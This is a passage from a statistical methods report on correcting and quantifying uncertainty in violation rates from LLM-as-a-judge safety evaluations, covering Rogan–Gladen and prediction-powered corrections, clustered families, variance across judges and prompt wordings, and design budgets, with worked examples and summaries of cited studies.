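False alarms and missed violations cancel when the true rate equals $(1-\mathrm{TNR})/(2-\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{TNR})$, which is 60% for the first judge and 40% for the second. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. If model X never violated the policy, the first judge's raw rate would still be about 15%. A judge that misses most violations and rarely raises a false alarm, like the small Qwen judges in Gao's test, understates nearly every rate.

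Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. They estimate the share of correct answers, but the same algebra applies here. The ordinary interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except where the judge's two kinds of error canceled. Their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate they tried.

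### Uncertainty in the error rates

The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from labels. With $m_1$ labelled violations and $m_0$ labelled non-violations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TNR}(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{J^2}.$$

Lee and colleagues use the ordinary variance $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$ for the first term. When scenarios come in families, we can use the clustered variance instead, which is 0.0200 for model X. Suppose people label 100 separate answers, and judge A catches 18 of 20 violations and passes 68 of 80 non-violations. Uncertainty from these labels raises the standard error from 18.9 to 19.4 points. With only 30 labels (9 of 10 and 17 of 20), it is 20.8 points. So with eight families, the choice of families matters far more than the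 number of labels. In a benchmark with hundreds of families, the labels could easily be the larger source of error.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each error count before computing the interval. Otherwise, a judge that got all ten labelled violations right would appear never to miss one.

They also give a rule for dividing the labels between violations and non-violations. With judge A's numbers, it gives 26 violations and 74 non-violations per 100 labels. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, and minimising the variance directly gives 17 and 83. A random draw would produce about 20 and 80, so a special design would gain little here. Designing the split is also awkward because nobody knows which answers are violations until someone labels them.

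The same labels could instead estimate the violation rate directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than this direct estimate, assuming unlimited judged answers. If the judge's two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the lower the violation rate, the higher they must be. When both are 90%, the correction helps only for true violation rates between 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 5%, both must be about 96%. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

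### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average error directly, without separate true-positive and true-negative rates. It takes the judge's rate over all the answers and adds the average gap between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p_{\text{all}} + (\bar y_{\text{labelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Suppose people label a random 20 of model X's 40 answers. They find three violations, and judge A flags those three and two others. The human rate is 15% and the judge's rate on the same answers is 25%, which is 10 points higher. Subtracting 10 points from the judge's 30% rate on all 40 answers gives a corrected rate of 20%.

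This takes the judge at its word about the difference between the labelled answers and the full set. The tuned version, PPI++, gives that difference a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

A weight of 1 gives the untuned estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight is the share of real violations among flagged answers minus the share among unflagged ones. In the example, the weight is 3/5 − 0/15 = 0.6, and the estimate is 15% + 0.6 × 5 points = 18%. Counting each of the judge's 12 flags as 0.6 of a violation gives the same result. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate stays close to the rate from the human labels alone instead of becoming unstable.

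Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large random samples, even the untuned version is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They are not the group behind *SameFact*. The table applies the variance formulas to a true rate of 20%, with 100 randomly chosen answers labeled by humans and another 1,000 that only the judge has read. It assumes that all the answers are independent.

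| Method | Standard error, judge with rates of 90% and 85% (points) | Standard error, judge with rates of 70% and 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3.1 | 3.6 |

In both cases, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the direct information they contain about the violation rate.

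Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on 414 to 494 human preferences for each of three pairs of models, using a random 10% as the labeled sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned method, 35 to 44 for the untuned one and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so even the tuned method seems to have gained no precision from these judges.

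### Where the labels come from

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's two error rates are the same for the labelled answers as for those under test. The difference matters when an evaluator takes labels from an older data set or selects answers for labelling so that many of them are violations.

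Suppose half the labelled answers are violations, and judge A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. It flags 52.5% of the labelled answers, so the human rate minus the judge's rate is −2.5 points. Untuned prediction-powered inference would correct model X's 30% to 27.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give the true rate, 20%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the labelled and tested answers had different true rates, and recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

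The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest. If people can label a random sample of the target model's own answers, the tuned prediction-powered estimate is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is for labels from other sources, and its accuracy then depends on whether the judge has the same error rates on the target model's answers.

### Sharing one calibration between target models

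The Rogan–Gladen correction can go wrong when a judge's error rates are estimated by labeling one model's answers and then applied to every other model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied considerably between target models, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much this can distort the corrected rates.

Suppose people label only model X's answers and find rates of 90% and 85%, but judge A passes 95% of model Y's non-violations instead of 85%. With model X's error rates, model Y's 20% becomes 6.7%. With its own, it becomes 17.6%. The corrected difference between the models is therefore 13.3 points with shared labels and 2.4 points with separate ones. In general, using model X's rates for model Y produces an error of

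$$\frac{\theta_Y\,(\mathrm{TPR}_Y-\mathrm{TPR}_X) - (1-\theta_Y)(\mathrm{TNR}_Y-\mathrm{TNR}_X)}{J_X}.$$

When violations are rare, $1-\theta_Y$ is close to 1, so a difference in false alarms does most of the harm.

When two models' rates are corrected with the same judge error rates, the difference between the corrected rates is the raw difference divided by $J$. The correction therefore widens the gap but cannot reverse it. If the judge's errors have put the wrong model ahead, the correction increases that model's lead.

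Fiedler found an example in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Two judge models assessed whether the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answers removed, led to the correct answer. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen by the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate by the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. That judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's labels put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

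Applying a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each model avoided a confident mistake, but the interval, −64 to 53 points, was too wide to show which model was ahead. The tuned prediction-powered estimate, with the same number of labels split between the two models, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, did not contain the true difference. The judge's $J$ on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

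Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each target model and checking whether the two values differ. A clear difference rules out sharing one estimate, but failing to find a difference does not show that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6. Raw scores can also give the right difference by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large substantially overstated both models' accuracy, but the errors cancelled, leaving a raw difference of 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6.

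To compare models X and Y, people should therefore label answers from both, preferably to the same scenarios so that the comparison stays paired. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this requirement. Fiedler shows that if it uses labels for another model's answers, the only weight that removes the bias is $1/J$, which makes it equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

### How good the judge has to be

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated experiments in which human scores would show no difference between conditions, and ran ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. A sound test would report a difference 5% of the time. On rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted κ, a range that many researchers call almost perfect. The false-positive rate returned to 5% only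 when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher κ lowered the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a κ of 0.81.

This is probably because a judge can agree closely with people and still slightly favour one condition. If its verdicts contain little random noise, the test registers that small bias as a real difference. The 37% depends on the biases that Arawjo gave the simulated judges, so it doesn't predict the rate for any particular judge. The corrected tests stayed close to 5% throughout, provided the labels were a random sample.

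The squared correlation between judge and human verdicts, $r^2$, determines how much a judge adds once its bias is corrected. With $m$ labels among $N$ judged answers, the tuned estimate is about as precise as

$$\frac{m}{1-r^2\,(1-m/N)}$$

human labels alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that $r^2$ should be at least 0.4, which increases the effective number of labels by about half when judged answers are plentiful. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. For yes-or-no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to κ of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. At a true rate of 20%, the judge with rates of 90% and 85% has an $r^2$ of 0.43 and just passes, while the one with 70% and 80% has 0.19 and fails.

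The gain is small when the benchmark is small. If people label 20 of 40 independent answers, adding the better judge's verdicts makes the estimated rate about as precise as 25 human labels alone would, so labeling five more answers by hand would help about as much.

Arawjo's evalstats package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels per condition, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. The package also requires at least 50 judged items, which would exclude the invented benchmark. The human labels must be for answers that nobody used to develop the judge. Even rewording the judge's prompt after reading a few of its disagreements with the human labels fits the judge to those answers and makes its errors look rarer than they are.

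Perfect agreement between the judge and the human labels on a small sample also needs care, because the method then treats the judge as error-free. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled answers per condition, one false alarm and one missed violation, and disclosing them.

### Labels from the same family

A judge that misreads one variant of the F2 story will probably misread others, so labels from the same family are partly redundant. If the gaps between human and judge verdicts have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, then 15 labels from three families carry as much information as five independent labels, and 16 labels from eight families carry as much as 11. People should therefore label a few randomly chosen answers in every family before labelling more in any one family. The standard formulas in all these papers treat the answers as independent, and Fiedler lists dependent test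 items among the cases left out.

When families are the same size and have the same number of labels, a simple remedy for prediction-powered inference is to correct each family's rate separately. Suppose people label two of model X's answers in each family and find only two errors, a false alarm in F2 and another in F7.

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
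| Judge A's rate (%) | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Human minus judge, two labels (points) | 0 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −12.5 |
| Corrected rate (%) | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 17.5 |

The evaluator then treats the eight corrected rates as the sample. Their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt 8$ is 12.6 points, and the t interval, computed on the logit scale, runs from about 3% to 63%. This interval accounts for both the choice of families and the choice of labelled answers, because each family's corrected rate already depends on which two answers people read. F7's corrected rate of −10% is impossible as a violation rate, but it has to stay in the average because replacing it with zero would bias the overall rate upwards.

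For less regular designs, the cluster bootstrap does the same job. The evaluator resamples whole families, keeping each family's judge verdicts and human labels together. In every resample, the evaluator recomputes the judge's rate and the quantities the correction needs (either the two error rates, or the average gap and the weight), then applies the correction.

If the labels come from a separate set of families, the evaluator resamples those families separately. The percentile interval is still too narrow when there are few families. The Rogan–Gladen correction can also be impossible to compute. If only F1 and F2 contain labelled violations, 10% of the resamples will include neither family, so their true-positive rate is undefined.

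### Combined resampling in a study of AI reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) combined a cluster bootstrap with Rogan–Gladen on a much larger data set to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, so each paper corresponds to a family. On 164 pairs labelled by hand, the judge correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs. The corrected rate is therefore $(p - 0.032)/0.840$.

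In each of 10,000 rounds, Kim and colleagues drew 82 papers with replacement, recomputed the judged rate, drew new values for the two error rates from binomial distributions, and applied the correction.

| Pairs of criticisms from | Judged rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
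| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The last rate hardly changes because this judge's false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is about 20%. The first rate falls by almost half, but that correction depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from three false alarms among 94 pairs. The exact interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 9%, and a value of 6% would reduce the first corrected rate to zero.

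The binomial draws treat the 164 labelled pairs as independent, although they come from only 32 papers. Resampling the pairs by paper would have been more consistent with the rest of the procedure and would probably have given wider intervals.

The larger assumption is that the error rates are constant. None of the labelled pairs compares two human reviewers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the error rates apply to such pairs. The labelled pairs also weren't a random sample. The non-matching pairs came from criticisms that experts had singled out as unique, which may make them easier to tell apart than typical pairs.

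This study needed the Rogan–Gladen correction because 43% of the pairs in the labelled set match, far more than in the full data. The judge's estimate of that share was slightly too low, so untuned prediction-powered inference would have raised the human rate from 6.0% to 9.7% instead of lowering it.

If error rates vary in a known way, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's rate, and then combining the results. Each group needs enough labels of its own, and few small benchmarks could supply them.

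### When people disagree

These corrections recover the rate that the human labellers would report, which is the true rate only if their labels are right. If people mislabel 10% of violations and 10% of other answers, they would report a rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%, and a perfect correction of the judge would also return 14%.

High agreement between people can hide this problem. In the study of AI reviewers, two experts independently decided whether each of 908 criticisms was correct. They agreed on 85.8%, but κ was only 0.28 because most criticisms were correct.

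Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. If the rule is a majority vote of three people, the target is the rate at which a majority would see a violation. Where reasonable people differ about what counts as a violation, the evaluator can instead record the split. An answer that two of three people call a violation gets a label of 2/3, and prediction-powered inference estimates the average share of people who would call an answer a violation. Rogan–Gladen in its usual form needs yes-or-no labels. If people can't reach substantial agreement, Arawjo recommends labelling everything by hand rather than adding a judge.

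### Estimates below zero

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the judge flags fewer answers than we would expect from false alarms alone. For example, if the judge has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, a judged rate of 10% gives a corrected rate of −6.7%. This can easily happen by chance when the true rate is low and there are few families.

Lee and colleagues truncate their intervals at 0 and 1, and Kim and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. This is reasonable for a single published rate. To compare two models or average several, the evaluator should use the untruncated values, because truncating first raises low estimates and distorts the difference between models.

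A strongly negative estimate suggests that the calibration doesn't fit the answers being judged. If judge A had flagged none of model X's 40 answers, the corrected rate would be −20%. With independent false alarms at a rate of 15%, the chance of no flags in 40 answers is about 0.15%, so the judge's false-alarm rate on these answers would probably be much lower than the rate estimated from the labels. If the whole interval lies below zero, truncating it at zero would leave 0% to 0%. The evaluator should label some of model X's own answers instead of publishing that interval.

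## Combining family and judge uncertainty

The interval for model X's violation rate under judge A, computed on the logit scale, is 8% to 68%. It accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of families. The rate for the same 40 answers is 45% under judge B and 17.5% under judge C. Whether those figures should widen judge A's interval depends on what the evaluator wants the violation rate to mean.

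### Fixed judges and judges as draws

An evaluator can define the violation rate as the rate measured by judge A, and fix the judge by specifying A's model version, instructions and settings in the benchmark. Another judge would measure a different quantity, so its disagreement with A adds no sampling error and the interval stays at 8% to 68%. This definition suits a developer who tracks successive versions of one model, or a policy that limits the rate measured by a named judge. The evaluator has to name the judge in any claim about the rate, and nobody can repeat the measurement once the provider withdraws the judge model.

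Alternatively, the evaluator can treat judge A as one draw from the judges they could reasonably have used. The claim is then about the average rate across those judges, and A's rate can differ from that average because A is stricter or more lenient than the average judge. Including that error gives an interval from about 5% to 79%.

Neither interval describes how often people would find a violation, which takes human labels to estimate.

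The two definitions are easy to mix. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing treats judge models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately, but computes an interval that allows for new judges. Messing acknowledges that this interval is too wide for a fixed panel. In simulations, it contained the panel's true rate 99% to 100% of the time. The opposite mistake is to compute an interval for one fixed judge and report the rate as a property of the target model.

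An evaluator who treats judges as random draws must also specify which judges are eligible. Anand measured how many judges are needed to separate 42 chat systems reliably on 30 questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality. The number was 25 based on a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, but five based on only the six current models.

### The parts of the variance

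Suppose $J$ judges each read every answer $R$ times, in a benchmark with $G$ families of $m$ scenarios. If the judges are draws, the variance of the average violation rate has six parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{Gm} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{JF}^2}{GJ} + \frac{\sigma_{JS}^2}{GmJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{GmJR}.$$

The first two are the family and scenario parts from before. The scenario part now includes the random variation in the target model's single answer, since all the judges score the same answer. The third part is the judges' overall strictness. The fourth covers judges that are unusually strict or lenient about particular families, and the fifth does the same for particular scenarios. The last is a judge's inconsistency when it scores the same answer again.

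Each part of the variance is divided by the number of units it is averaged over. The judge part is divided only by the number of judges, $J$, so adding scenarios does not reduce it. If judge B is too strict, it will be too strict on new scenarios as well, and adding them only makes the estimate of its strictness more precise.

In the invented data, the three judges' rates have a standard deviation of 13.8 points (a variance of 190 squared points). Even if all three judges were equally strict in the long run, their differing reactions to these particular families would produce about 21 squared points of variance on average. Subtracting that leaves 169, or a standard deviation of 13.0 points.

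The other parts come from the same kind of analysis of variance as the intraclass correlation. This analysis needs verdicts for each scenario, so suppose that judge B flags everything judge A flags, and judge A flags everything judge C flags. With one reading per answer, the analysis cannot separate the judge-by-scenario part from the residual. The table gives the parts in squared percentage points.

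| Part | 8 families, 1 judge | 8 families, 3 judges | 80 families, 1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 128 | 128 | 13 |
| Scenario | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Judge | 169 | 56 | 169 |
| Judge-by-family | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Judge-by-scenario and residual | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 327 | 201 | 185 |
| Standard error (points) | 18.1 | 14.2 | 13.6 |

With one judge, using ten times as many families reduces the standard error by only a quarter, and no number of families would bring it below 13.0 points. An interval that ignores judge uncertainty would keep narrowing around judge A's rate as families are added, so it would miss the average across judges more and more often. Messing found this on Chatbot Arena, where the target was the average over three judges and five wordings. Ordinary intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000.

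The residual variance usually matters least, even when it looks large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judge models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in single scores came from the judges' random variation on the same answer. Averaging over many answers removes most of that noise.

When an evaluator compares target models, a judge's overall strictness cancels out, but the model-by-judge interaction remains. Its variance is also divided only by the number of judges, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. Anand calculated the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect on MT-Bench, using a scale from 0 to 5. It was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with all 80. The 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were all smaller than 0.54, with a median of 0.17.

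### Messing's study of a safety benchmark

Messing applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models each answered 36 of its prompts, which left 141 answers after three refusals were dropped. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged each answer under five wordings of the instructions and at three temperatures, repeating each combination eight times. The judges gave about 50,000 verdicts and found a violation in roughly 6% of them.

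Messing's paper divides up the variance of a single verdict in the supporting information and the variance of the overall rate in the main text. For a single verdict, the largest part is judge-by-item variance, at 44%. For the overall rate, that part is only 16.7%, and the largest is the judges' overall strictness, at 43.8%. The shares differ because judge-by-item disagreement averages out over 141 items and three judges, while strictness averages out over only three judges. The main-text figures imply that strictness accounts for less than 1% of the variance of a single verdict. A small systematic difference between judges can therefore be the largest source of error in a benchmark's overall rate.

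The same distinction affects the study's finding that using one judge instead of three raises the variance of the overall rate by 106%. That figure comes from a formula in the supporting information that has no term for overall strictness. The main text's formula adds one, and its variance shares imply an increase of about 146%. Without the term, doubling the number of items appears to be the most effective change because it cuts the variance by 38.7%. The cut is only about 20% when the term is included, and the main text recommends adding judges first.

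Messing also checked how often intervals from a single configuration contained the average over all 45 configurations (five wordings, three judges and three temperatures). Ordinary intervals did so for 36 configurations (80%), and intervals that allowed for the other sources of variance did so for 42 (93%). This test is lenient because the average comes from the same 141 items as the intervals, so the choice of items causes no error. Both kinds of interval would probably contain the average less often if it came from a fresh set of prompts.

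The 141 items are also not independent. Each is one model's answer to a prompt, and nearly every prompt appears four times, so the items form 36 families in this report's sense. Messing groups items by 12 hazard categories but not by prompt. If answers to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 141 items would carry as much information as about 57 independent ones. Adjusting both the item and judge-by-item parts of the variance for this would raise the standard error by about a quarter. The decomposition also leaves out the interaction between target models and judges, which determines whether the ranking of models changes when the judge does.

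### What three judges can show about other judges

Three judges are enough to show that a rate depends on the judge, but they give a very poor estimate of how much. If judges' rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three of them runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For the invented data, that is 7 to 87 points. (No set of rates between 0% and 100% can have a true standard deviation above 50.)

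Messing's leave-one-judge-out check shows only that no single member of the panel is responsible for the result. The three judge-related parts make up 73% of the variance with the full panel, and between 68% and 83% when any one judge is removed. Trying other panels is a better test, and Messing did this with 24 of the items and nine judges in three groups. Judge-by-item disagreement accounted for 24% of the variance of single verdicts with the original panel, 28% with three open-weight models and 61% with three frontier models from different developers. The share for overall strictness ranged from 0.1% to 4.0% and was also highest with the frontier panel. An evaluator who had tested only the original panel would have badly underestimated how much frontier judges disagree.

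The number of judges can also overstate the number of independent draws. In a test of five open-weight judges, Anand found about twice as much disagreement between judges from different model lines as between judges from the same line, after adjusting for how each used the scale. Six versions of one developer's model are therefore a poor sample of the judges other evaluators might use.

Software that treats judges as fixed may calculate their variance by dividing by $J$ instead of $J-1$, as Messing does. This is correct for describing the three judges, but for generalising to others it makes the variance a third too small and would reduce the 13.8 points to 11.2.

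### Why wording looks unimportant in one study and decisive in another

Messing found that the wording of the judge's instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall rate. Zhang's 12 prompts moved DeepSeek V3's rate by 24.2 points. The results differ mostly because the two studies measured different things.

The violation rate was near 6% in Messing's data, while DeepSeek V3's averaged 26% across Zhang's prompts. A rate near 6% has little room to fall, and most of the answers behind it are clearly safe under any wording. Zhang's two smallest swings were also for the models with average rates below 6%, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2.

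The effect of prompt wording also sounds larger when reported as a swing in points than as a share of variance. DeepSeek V3's rates had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across wordings, which is about 4% of the variance of a single verdict. But with 400 requests and one wording, the same 8.8 points would be more than 90% of the variance of the overall rate. Either percentage is hard to interpret unless the study states which variance it divides up and how many wordings it averages over.

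The most important difference is that Messing's 0.5% covers only the effects of wording that all three judges share. If one wording makes GPT-4o stricter and Claude Haiku more lenient, that effect counts toward a separate wording-by-judge part, which was 12.4% even after averaging over five wordings and three judges. For one judge with one wording, that part would be 15 times as large in absolute terms and the largest of all the parts. Using the standard error in Messing's supporting information, this works out to a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. Twelve wordings with that spread would typically produce a swing of about 8 points, which is substantial for a rate of 6%. Zhang's main experiment used a single judge, so its swings include both kinds of effect.

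Differences in wording probably account for some of the remaining gap. A language model wrote most of Messing's variants by paraphrasing one instruction, and Messing warns that such paraphrases may be more alike than prompts researchers write independently. Zhang's prompts were more varied by design. The choice of which wordings to include can also greatly change the estimate. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, which has no judge, wording contributed 2.7% of the variance with four prompts. A fifth prompt mistakenly omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before giving one. Including that prompt would have raised the share to 70%.

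Every judge has to use every wording to separate the effects of wording and judge model. Zhang's supplementary experiment used three judge models but gave them different wordings. GLM-5 appeared to be the strictest, with an average violation rate of 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 had received the four wordings that produced the highest rates in the main experiment. Sonnet's average with those wordings was about 17%, so GLM-5 was probably the more lenient of the two.

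### Dividing a budget between families and judges

A decision study uses variance estimates from a pilot to compare designs before any of them is run. The evaluator puts different numbers of families, scenarios, judges and repeats into the variance formula, calculates the standard error and cost of each design, and picks the most precise one within budget.

Messing compared 360 designs this way, starting from 141 items with one judge, one wording and no repeats. Three judges with three wordings each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. With no increase in budget, using fewer items and more judges would still reduce the standard error by 9%.

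For the invented benchmark, with five scenarios per family, the variance in squared points is approximately

$$\frac{1100}{G} + \frac{169}{J} + \frac{164}{GJ}.$$

| Families | Standard error with 1 judge (points) | With 3 judges | With 6 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 13.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Eight families scored by three judges give as precise an estimate as 40 families scored by one. Adding two judges requires 80 more calls on existing answers, while adding 32 families requires 160 new scenarios. With three judges, however, the families are again the main source of error, and adding three more judges reduces the standard error by only 1.2 points.

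Let $k$ be the cost of writing a family and running the target model on it, $w$ the cost of having one judge score that family, and $B$ the total budget. Minimising the variance then gives

$$J^* = \sqrt{\frac{169\,B + 164\,k}{1100\,w}}.$$

The best number of variants per family does not depend on the budget, but the best number of judges grows with it, because a larger budget pays for more families, and adding families does not reduce the error from differences in judges' strictness. If a family costs ten times as much as one judge's scoring of it, a budget for eight families and one judge would be better spent on six families and four judges, which lowers the standard error from 18.1 to 15.2 points. I would still keep the eight families, because six may miss a danger altogether and the estimate of 169 comes from only three judges.

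All of this applies only if judges are draws. For a fixed judge, the money should go to families.

Pilots give rough guidance. In a separate test on political texts, Messing used 30 items and three wordings to predict the variance of a design with 150 items and five wordings. The prediction was within 6% when judges compared two answers, but it was 26% too low when they gave ratings. In both cases the pilot correctly identified the largest source of variance.

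Having a judge score the same answer repeatedly is useful mainly when individual verdicts matter. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) describes a method that divides a fixed number of judge calls among the answers, giving more to those whose scores vary most, to limit the largest error in any one answer's score. This could help an evaluator decide which answers to send to human reviewers, but it would not make a strict judge more lenient.

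Improving the judges' instructions may cost less than adding judges. Anand compared a generic scoring rubric with MT-Bench's own, which has a wider scale and gives the judge reference answers for some questions. On matched material, switching to MT-Bench's rubric cut the number of judges needed for reliable comparisons from 18 to three. When judges chose the better of two answers, one judge was enough. However, the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so each pair has to be shown in both orders. These comparisons can rank two target models, but they do not produce a violation rate.

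### The available intervals

The table applies the main options to model X, with t intervals on both scales.

| What the interval describes | Estimate | Standard error (points) | t interval | On the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, fixed | 30.0% | 14.1 | −3.4% to 63.4% | 8.0% to 67.8% |
| Judge B, fixed | 45.0% | 14.5 | 10.7% to 79.3% | 17.0% to 76.6% |
| Judge C, fixed | 17.5% | 8.0 | −1.3% to 36.3% | 5.4% to 43.9% |
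| Envelope of the three | – | – | −3.4% to 79.3% | 5.4% to 76.6% |
| Average of the three, fixed | 30.8% | 12.0 | 2.4% to 59.2% | 10.5% to 62.8% |
| Average of the three, as draws | 30.8% | 14.2 | −1.8% to 63.4% | 8.8% to 67.3% |
| Judge A, as one draw | 30.0% | 18.1 | −16% to 76% | 4.5% to 79.5% |

Separate intervals for each judge need the fewest assumptions. They are appropriate when the judges are fixed, and useful even when they aren't, because they show readers how much the estimates differ between judges. Their overlap does not mean that the judges agree, since the interval for the paired difference between judges A and B was 3 to 27 points, which excludes zero.

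The envelope runs from the lowest limit of any judge's interval to the highest. If one of the three judges is right and nobody knows which, the envelope contains the true rate at least as often as that judge's own interval does. It is also useful for decisions that should hold under every judge on the panel. On the logit scale, all three intervals lie above 5%, so model X would fail a requirement that the rate be below 5%, whichever judge was used. But the envelope does not account for a fourth judge, and it can only widen as judges are added, so envelopes from studies with different numbers of judges are not comparable.

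The last two rows of the table treat judges as random draws. They use Satterthwaite's approximation to combine the seven degrees of freedom from the families with the two from the judges, which gives about eight for the average of three judges and five for judge A alone. These figures are optimistic because the judge part rests on only three numbers. Even with the 40 answers held fixed, uncertainty from the choice of judges, with two degrees of freedom, gives an interval of −3.4% to 65.0%. I would use these intervals to show that judge uncertainty is as large as family uncertainty in these data, but would not rely on their exact limits.

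A two-way bootstrap avoids the approximation but not the shortage of judges. It works like this:

1. Draw eight families with replacement.
2. Draw three judges with replacement, and apply the same three to every family drawn.
3. Average the verdicts, repeat thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For model X, the interval is about 8% to 59%, with a standard error of 13.1 points instead of 14.2. Three judges can form only ten different panels, and 30% of the resamples leave out judge B. On average, the bootstrap understates the judge part of the variance by a third, for the same reason that the family bootstrap needed the 8/7 correction. With ten judges the shortfall would be 10%, and the method would be reasonable if there were also 30 or more families. Drawing a new judge for each family would be a mistake with any number of judges and families, because it treats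 a judge's strictness as noise that averages out over families.

A multilevel model can include judge and judge-by-family effects alongside the family effects. With three judges, the result depends heavily on the prior for the standard deviation between judges. A prior that kept it below 5 points would remove most of the judge component of the uncertainty, whatever the three rates were. The model is easier to defend when the evaluator has other evidence about the judges, such as their verdicts on many other target models. Published results can at least rule out bad priors. In the deception case study in *ASSERT*, the three judges' rates had a standard deviation of 8 points for one target model, 20 for another and 24 for the third.

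None of these methods can make the comparison between models X and Y conclusive. Only judges A and B scored both models, and their differences are 10 and −7.5 points, with an average of 1.25. Generalising beyond these two judges requires a t multiplier of 12.7, which gives an interval of 1.25 ± 111 points, wider than the whole range of possible differences. The evaluator can report the two differences as results for these judges only, or find more judges.

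## What a report should state

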